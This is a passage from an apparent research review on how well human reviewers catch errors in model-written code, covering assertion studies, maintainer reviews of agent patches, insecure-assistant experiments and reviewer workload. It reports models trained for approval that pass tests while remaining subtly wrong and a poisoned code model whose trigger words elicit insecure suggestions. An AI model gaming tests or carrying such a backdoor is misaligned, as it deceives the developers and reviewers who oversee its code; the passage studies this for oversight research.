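An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program with an error if it is false. The experiment used postconditions, which are assertions about what a function returns. Some researchers want models to write postconditions alongside code, so that a programmer can check one line about the program's behaviour instead of reading all the code. This saves work only if the programmer can tell a correct postcondition from an incorrect one.

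One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition requires the returned list, `ret`, to equal

`sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`.

This assertion goes through the first list, `l1`, and keeps every value that is also in the second list, `l2`, and occurs exactly once in the result. The count doesn't remove repeats, though it appears to, because it checks the result, which has none, instead of the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion rebuilds the answer as [1, 1], so it raises an error. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. Trying a list with a repeated value would have exposed the fault.

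Results varied greatly between functions. These four had some of the largest and smallest differences between the two versions:

| Function | Recognized the correct assertion | Caught the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared elements of two lists | 92% | 10% |
| Whether two numbers are close together | 77% | 18% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 82% |
| A condition on whole numbers | 82% | 75% |

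About 720 judgements covered 52 assertions, an average of 14 each, so any single percentage could easily be off by 20 points. In the third row, though, most people rejected a correct assertion about brackets, so they did not simply approve whatever they saw.

Participants leaned towards approval overall, accepting roughly 62% of the assertions even though they saw correct and incorrect ones about equally often. People who were just as good at telling the two apart but had no such leaning would have been right a little over 60% of the time on both. The 49% therefore reflects a readiness to accept as well as difficulty in spotting errors. The researchers suggest that people may trust machine-written work too easily, or that finding a flaw in a logical statement may take more effort than confirming it. The experiment included no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show whether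 machine authorship mattered.

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both trained with human feedback, wrote the assertions, but the experiment included no version of either model without that training. The researchers selected functions for which they had one correct assertion and one with a logical error, and dropped assertions that were trivial or very long. The 51% miss rate applies only to this selection, and a random sample of the models' mistakes might be easier or harder to catch.

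### Confidence and experience

Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a 0-to-5 scale, regardless of whether the assertion was correct and whether they judged it correctly. A team could not have used these ratings to choose which approvals to recheck. Confidence was more informative in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where most of the additional mistaken approvals were made at the lower of two confidence levels.

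Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about the same time. Some participants may have missed errors because they stopped too soon, but confirming a suspected error also takes time, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading would have helped.

Programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions and use of language models did not predict how accurately participants judged the assertions. This agrees with the weak results for years of experience in security review. About two-thirds of the participants in this study were professional developers. But each person judged at most ten assertions, only about half of them incorrect, so individual scores are very noisy. The paper gives no effect size or interval for experience, so a moderate benefit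 remains possible. These characteristics are also only rough proxies for ability.

### What explanations did

A model can also explain an assertion in plain English, and the researchers predicted that good explanations would help. They gave each assertion either no comment or one of four kinds. An exact comment described the same conditions as the assertion. An over-specified comment added a condition, an under-specified comment omitted one, and an incorrect comment did both.

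Comments made no significant difference to accuracy compared with having none, even when they were exact. Participants took between 105 and 115 seconds when there was a comment to read, up from 94 without one.

Under-specified comments seemed to do harm. Participants who read them were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had no comment. The statistically significant difference was between under-specified and exact comments, with the odds of a right answer 42% lower for under-specified ones (*p* = 0.037). People were also more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

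The paper's warning about "low-quality explanations" is broader than this evidence supports. The significant drop was for comments that left something out, and the paper reports no such drop for comments that were incorrect. It also doesn't correct for comparing several kinds of comment, so the *p*-value of 0.037 is only suggestive. If the result holds up, one plausible reason is that an under-specified comment can be entirely true. A reader who checks it against the function finds no contradiction and may not notice that the assertion contains a further condition.

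### How programmers looked for errors

The researchers asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each, to learn how people reached their verdicts. They mostly read the English description first and then checked the code against it. Many compared the two clause by clause, which worked well when the error was a missing requirement. One participant noticed at once that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion".

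Comparing clause by clause helps much less with the assertion about shared elements. The assertion has parts that check membership in both lists and sorting, and another that appears to handle repeats, so every requirement seems to be covered. One of these parts works incorrectly, and a reader has to trace an example to see the error.

Developers usually used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. In 29 of the 50 responses, the developer judged the assertion incorrect, and 18 of those included an example on which it failed. In 14 of the 18, the developer had already begun to doubt the assertion after comparing clauses, tracing the logic or following a hunch. Developers were therefore less likely to look for a counterexample when an assertion aroused no suspicion. The same habit would explain why reviewers let through programs that look right and pass a few easy tests.

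Developers were wrong in 7 of the 12 responses in which they relied at least partly on intuition, and in 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the errors, because people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard to judge.

The ten developers got 39 of the 50 judgements right, or 78%, well above the average in the main experiment. Explaining their reasoning to an observer may have made them more careful. They also had exact comments throughout, and nine of them had more than five years of programming experience. The five functions were chosen from the extremes of the earlier results, so the selection could also explain the difference.

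Incorrect assertions had slightly higher cyclomatic complexity than correct ones (4.85 against 4.28), but a statistical analysis found that this did not explain the difference in how accurately people judged them. This is another reason to doubt that the rise in cyclomatic complexity Wen and colleagues observed after approval training was enough on its own to make errors harder to catch.

Participants did somewhat better at judging an assertion's completeness, meaning how much of the function's behaviour it covered. Their ratings for correct assertions rose with the number of deliberately introduced bugs each assertion could detect. The correlation was only 0.18, too weak to make a rating reliable for any single assertion, though the paper concludes that developers understand completeness intuitively.

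### Students repairing a model's code

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) compared responses to inserted and emergent bugs on a much larger scale. They analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task in English, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, wrote the program. The students could then edit the code or send another prompt.

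The software ran each program on hidden tests before showing it to the student. If the program failed, it already had an emergent bug, and the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the same model wrote up to five faulty variants, and the student received the first one that compiled and failed the tests. In about 7% of exchanges, no variant did both, and the student received the correct program. One inserted bug started a loop one position past the end of a list, and another counted every negative number twice.

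The study did not measure how often students noticed bugs. The instructors had warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and running the code showed which tests failed. The results concern what people do once they know that a program is wrong.

| Response to the first buggy program in a session | Emergent bug | Inserted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Sent a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
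| Succeeded immediately, all responses | 51% | 90% |
| Succeeded immediately after editing | 63% | 92% |
| Typical (median) size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

Students who edited the code had far more success with inserted bugs than with emergent ones, and made much smaller changes to fix them. When students sent a new prompt instead, they often responded to an emergent bug by extending the task description or correcting the function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. With an inserted bug, they more often gave the model hints about a repair or repeated their request.

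The study's design favours inserted bugs in this comparison. A student saw an inserted bug only after her prompt had produced a correct program, so the model could solve the task and a small repair would restore the solution. Emergent bugs often came from an incomplete prompt and were much more common on harder tasks. On the task about adding binary numbers, 93% of first programs had an emergent bug. The difference in immediate success still held within each of the other four tasks, but the preference for editing inserted bugs was statistically clear only on the two easiest tasks.

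If a student responded to an inserted bug with another prompt, Pădurean and colleagues counted the prompt as a success if the model's next program passed the tests, without any new bug inserted. These prompts had an 88% success rate, which is unsurprising because the model had just solved the same problem, and the rate mostly reflects the model's ability.

These results are further evidence that inserted bugs are a poor substitute for a model's own mistakes, at least in studies of repair. Detection could follow the opposite pattern, because a fault that takes four characters to fix leaves the rest of the program looking right. A reviewer without failing tests might miss it more easily than an error in the program's basic approach.

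Beginners are also poor stand-ins for skilled reviewers. A professional would probably write a more complete prompt, avoid some of the emergent bugs, and might recognize an unsuitable method sooner. Students received credit for solving two of the five tasks, so those who attempted the harder ones were partly self-selected. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than a model's, but working programmers spend more time reading other people's code. The study didn't vary GPT-4o-mini's training. It also has no record of what each student noticed, so it doesn't provide even a baseline miss rate.

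### Maintainers reviewing patches that passed the tests

The most experienced judges of machine-written code in this group were maintainers of large open-source projects. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review 296 patches by coding agents. The patches addressed real problems from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

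The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, a code-sharing website, without knowing whether people or models had written them. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed an automatic grader. Maintainers who wanted changes recorded whether the patch failed to solve the problem, broke other code or fell short of the project's standards.

Maintainers would have accepted about a third to a half of the agent patches that passed the tests. To allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing, METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing patches.

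Experienced reviewers often reject code that passes tests. But the study doesn't establish how often they were right, because it had no independent measure of correctness. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, even though the code may have worked. When they reported that a patch failed to solve the problem, nobody verified it. A patch that both the tests and the maintainer accepted could still contain a bug, which is the kind of miss that matters most here.

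The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted. They could have been mistaken, applied standards that had changed since, or found faults that earlier reviewers had missed. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of their objections were probably minor.

METR also had maintainers review 31 agent patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They approved a patch for only one problem. METR used this result to estimate how often the tests reject valid work, but it is also evidence of how often reviewers miss faulty code. If the failing patches were wrong, the maintainers caught nearly all of them. But the sample was small and not random, and the maintainers were strict in general. Patches that fail the tests may also have more obvious faults than those that pass.

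The share of patches that passed the tests but drew complaints about basic functionality rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. We would expect this if training improved a model's ability to pass tests faster than its ability to solve problems. But many more of the newer model's patches passed, so the number of faulty passing patches could rise even if each passing patch were just as reliable as before.

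The tests are a doubtful standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. METR's maintainers therefore provide useful information that the tests lack, even though their verdicts can't serve as an answer key. METR did not include versions of the five commercial models from before approval training, so its results provide no direct evidence about the detection gap.

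### Writing code with an insecure assistant

Earlier user studies of people writing code with a model's help measured how many flaws ended up in the finished program. That number depends on both what the model suggested and what the programmer noticed.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. The 33 who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code on four of the tasks than the 14 who did not. On a database task, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the others wrote code open to SQL injection. Yet people with the assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure.

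Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. On a task about restricting access to files, assisted participants with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure solutions. But only about four assisted participants produced a secure solution, so the size of this difference is unreliable. Across all five tasks, people with more years of programming tended to write more secure code, though the result just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Perry and colleagues describe Codex as a model trained on public code and do not mention training it for approval.

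*Lost at C* (2022) tested a weaker Codex model and found a milder effect. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), the study's participants who wrote C code with the model's suggestions introduced 10% more security bugs than those who worked without them.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test, given to 30 professional developers. The researchers had trained an open code model on vulnerable examples so that it would suggest insecure code when a request contained certain words. This was what Wen and colleagues call intended sophistry, and the model had no approval training. Of the ten developers whose tool wrote whole pieces of code, between seven and nine accepted its insecure suggestion, depending on the flaw.

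Some of the developers who used the tool would have made the same mistake anyway, since nine of the ten who worked without one also wrote code that was open to SQL injection. The tool made a much clearer difference to encryption, where eight of the ten developers who used it accepted an unsafe method, compared with only one of the nine who completed that task without a tool.

The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, but Oh and colleagues found no significant correlation between experience and resistance to the bad suggestions. Security specialists were not clearly better either, though each group had only four of them. As in the security-review experiments, people didn't always use the knowledge they had. Several participants already knew about the risks but concentrated on making the program work in the time available. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure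 the secure coding."

The results on confidence were more mixed than in the assertions experiment. Developers said they had little confidence in their understanding of the encryption and network code. But all ten developers who had the tool that wrote whole pieces of code rated the network task "very easy", and seven of them accepted the flawed code. People can know that they don't fully understand a program and still submit it because it runs.

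Later research has mostly counted insecure code without testing whether anyone notices it. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found security weaknesses in 29.5% of the machine-written Python snippets it examined in real projects. All seven popular models tested in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) wrote vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. All these models had presumably received some approval training.

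## Review time, workload and attention

Reviewers may miss wrong code mainly because they run out of time. If so, longer reviews should help, although the benefit could depend on the reviewer's skill and on who or what wrote the code. There is reasonable evidence that reviewers find more defects when they work more slowly. But nobody appears to have tested whether extra time helps skilled reviewers more than others, or whether it closes the detection gap.

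### Reviewing speed and defects found

In the Personal Software Process (PSP), developers review their own programs and record the time they spend and the defects they find. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed PSP data on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Reviewing speed significantly affected the share of defects developers removed, even after the analysis accounted for each developer's ability. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or slower, reviews found more than half of the defects in code.

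Adjusting for ability largely answers the objection that better programmers reviewed more slowly. However, these records come from ordinary practice, where nobody assigned the pace, so conscientious people may have both read more slowly and found more errors. The adjustment also doesn't show whether extra time helps strong developers more than weak ones, which researchers would need to test separately.

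At the recommended 200 lines an hour, a reviewer covers about 33 lines in ten minutes. The length cap in Wen and colleagues' experiment probably kept programs to a few dozen lines at most, so the reviewers were working at roughly that speed. But solutions to contest puzzles are denser than most code, and the reviewers also had to read the problem and write tests in those ten minutes. OpenAI's contractors spent about fifty minutes on a similar amount of code and still missed many inserted bugs.

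Finding some faults may depend less on time than on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several parts of the code. The link was weak for other defects. The trained model's parallel-lines program, with its two markers, presumably makes similar demands on memory. A reviewer with an hour could write down each step, but the extra time might not help her much if she only reread the code and kept losing track.

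### The same bug in the first file and the last

Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a file's position affects what reviewers find in it. They asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files each contained a bug, and the researchers didn't tell participants about either one. One bug denied customers at membership level 2 the 10% discount promised in the documentation. The other was a missing `break`, the statement that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program doubled the shipping cost for British customers. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which faulty file came first and which came last.

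| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

People were clearly less likely to find the discount bug when it was in the last file (*p* = 0.011). The paper reports 64% lower odds, which means the share of people who found it fell by about 41%. The smaller difference for the missing `break` could easily be chance (*p* = 0.346). But its 95% confidence interval runs from a detection rate about 10 percentage points higher in the last file to one 28 points higher in the first, so position may have mattered just as much for both bugs.

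Every participant had one bug in the first file and one in the last, so we can also combine the results. Of the 50 people who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

The discount bug resembles the faults that Wen and colleagues' reviewers missed, because the program is wrong for a single value and right for every other customer. Moving the bug from the first file to the last raised its miss rate by 25 points, from 39% to 64%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval training raised the miss rate by 18.3 points. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but file order can evidently have a large effect on the miss rate.

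Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Each faulty file had about 45 lines, so these times correspond to roughly 315 and 445 lines an hour, both well above 200. Participants may have read even faster than this, since a file can be on screen while nobody reads it. The shorter time on the last file is consistent with a gradual loss of attention, but participants may also have decided they had spent long enough on the review. About three-quarters did not think a file's position had affected whether they found the bugs, so they had little reason to guard against such an effect.

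Yet people who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug. If the paper measured time in minutes, as its figures suggest, ten extra minutes would multiply the odds of finding the discount bug by between 0.8 and 1.2. This seems to conflict with the PSP results, but the experiment did not assign review times, so a reviewer may have taken longer because she was thorough or because she was confused. Experience with professional development, Java or code review made no significant difference either.

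### Does a machine-written label make people look harder?

Reviewers might make up for misleading code by taking more care over anything a model wrote. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea with 32 practitioners who averaged seven years in the software industry. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others without it, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

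An eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between them. Participants fixated for longer on labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds (33%) on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line passage. The jumps stayed about the same length. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that people took longer over labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, though many participants believed they had been more thorough.

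That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Someone who reads the same lines twice makes jumps of the same length but may well have checked more. Counting the faults people found would have been a better test. The researchers had planted faults in all four files, but they deliberately did not evaluate detection, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They also supplied no tests. The experiment shows how long people looked at the code, but not whether they caught more of its faults.

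Twelve of the 32 participants said they applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted models more tended to check the code's style and consistency and worry less about its logic, while those who trusted models less concentrated on the logic. Extra time spent on style would not help much in catching subtly wrong code. Khojah and colleagues summarize an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. That shift would be a poor use of attention if the model had learned to pass the tests.

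### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

In ordinary work, reviewers have to divide their time among a growing number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer with AI. By April 2026, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably closer to an upper bound than to the industry average.

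| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Typical (median) size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

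Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the changes grew longer. Since volume tripled, the percentages imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number without a human reviewer's comment rose about fourfold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing, so these figures don't measure thoroughness directly. But they are what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for detailed work and let the rest through more quickly.

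It is less clear whether people elsewhere are checking a smaller share of machine-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones.

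Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' code receives more independent review than people's code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she doesn't. If she read the code at all, she read it with the same assumptions she had when she wrote the request.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans review about 80% of ordinary pull requests in open-source AI projects, and that the rate is typically 8.1 points lower for AI-written ones. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap. The rate is below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

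### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality at the company they studied. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That fall does not by itself show that reviewers, human or automated, were still catching the bugs, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault after the code has merged and undoes the change instead of patching it.

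Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. At first, reviewers miss 30 of these, and colleagues later undo 12. The faults then become subtler. Reviewers now miss 50, but colleagues still undo only 12, because subtle faults take longer to surface. The revert rate stays at 12 per 1,000 changes, even though the miss rate has risen from 30% to 50%.

The company's records don't rule out something like this. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the added fixes addressed old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the check would miss fixes by other people and faults that took longer to appear.

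The study also found that AI-written pull requests were less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier work. This result does not show how often developers later undid the AI-written pull requests, and He and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out quality costs".

### What reviewers report

Surveys can show whether reviewers feel rushed, but not how many bugs they miss. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the work as an intern there. Only 9% of invitees gave usable answers, and those with strong views about review may have been more likely to reply.

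| Experience while reviewing | At least half the time | More often since AI-assisted coding | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| A review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Developers can report subtly incorrect code only if someone eventually notices it. If reviewers got worse at spotting such errors, the last row could show an improvement while the problem grew.

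Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads. One said of people who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Some interviewees used to ration their attention by looking less closely at changes from colleagues whose code usually worked. They could no longer rely on this, because a colleague's record is less informative when nobody knows how carefully she read what the model wrote. This could hinder experienced reviewers more than newcomers, because experienced reviewers have had longer to learn whose code needs checking.

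In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of the open-source reviewers surveyed considered low-effort AI-generated contributions from newcomers a problem, including 25.9% who considered them a major one.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not, perhaps because busy people are more likely to adopt the tools. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. They may be right, but the programmers who judged machine-written assertions were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

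### Could more time close the gap?

More time could lower the miss rate for every model's code and still leave a large detection gap. Suppose a reviewer uses the extra minutes to run more easy tests. As in the earlier invented example, each test exposes a wrong program with probability 0.5 before approval training and 0.1 after it. If the tests are independent, the gap after *k* tests is

0.9ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ.

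| Easy tests | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 40.0 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% | 60.4 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53.1% | 51.6 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 12.2 |

Each additional test lowers the miss rate for both models, but the gap between the two rates widens from one test to three before it starts to narrow. A reviewer who had time for six tests instead of three would catch more wrong programs from both models, but most of the gap would remain. The gap would close even more slowly if her tests resembled one another.

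With extra time, a skilled tester might check the program against a slow but correct solution of her own on thousands of random inputs. This would catch many wrong programs that pass every easy test, but few people could do it within ten minutes. Extra time might therefore help her much more than a reviewer who would only run more easy tests, and it might close most of the gap only for her.

To test this, researchers would have to measure reviewers' ability beforehand, randomly assign them short or long time limits, and show them programs the model wrote before and after approval training. Even with only two levels of ability, two time limits and two sets of programs, there would be eight combinations, and comparing miss rates across them would take far more than ten reviewers.
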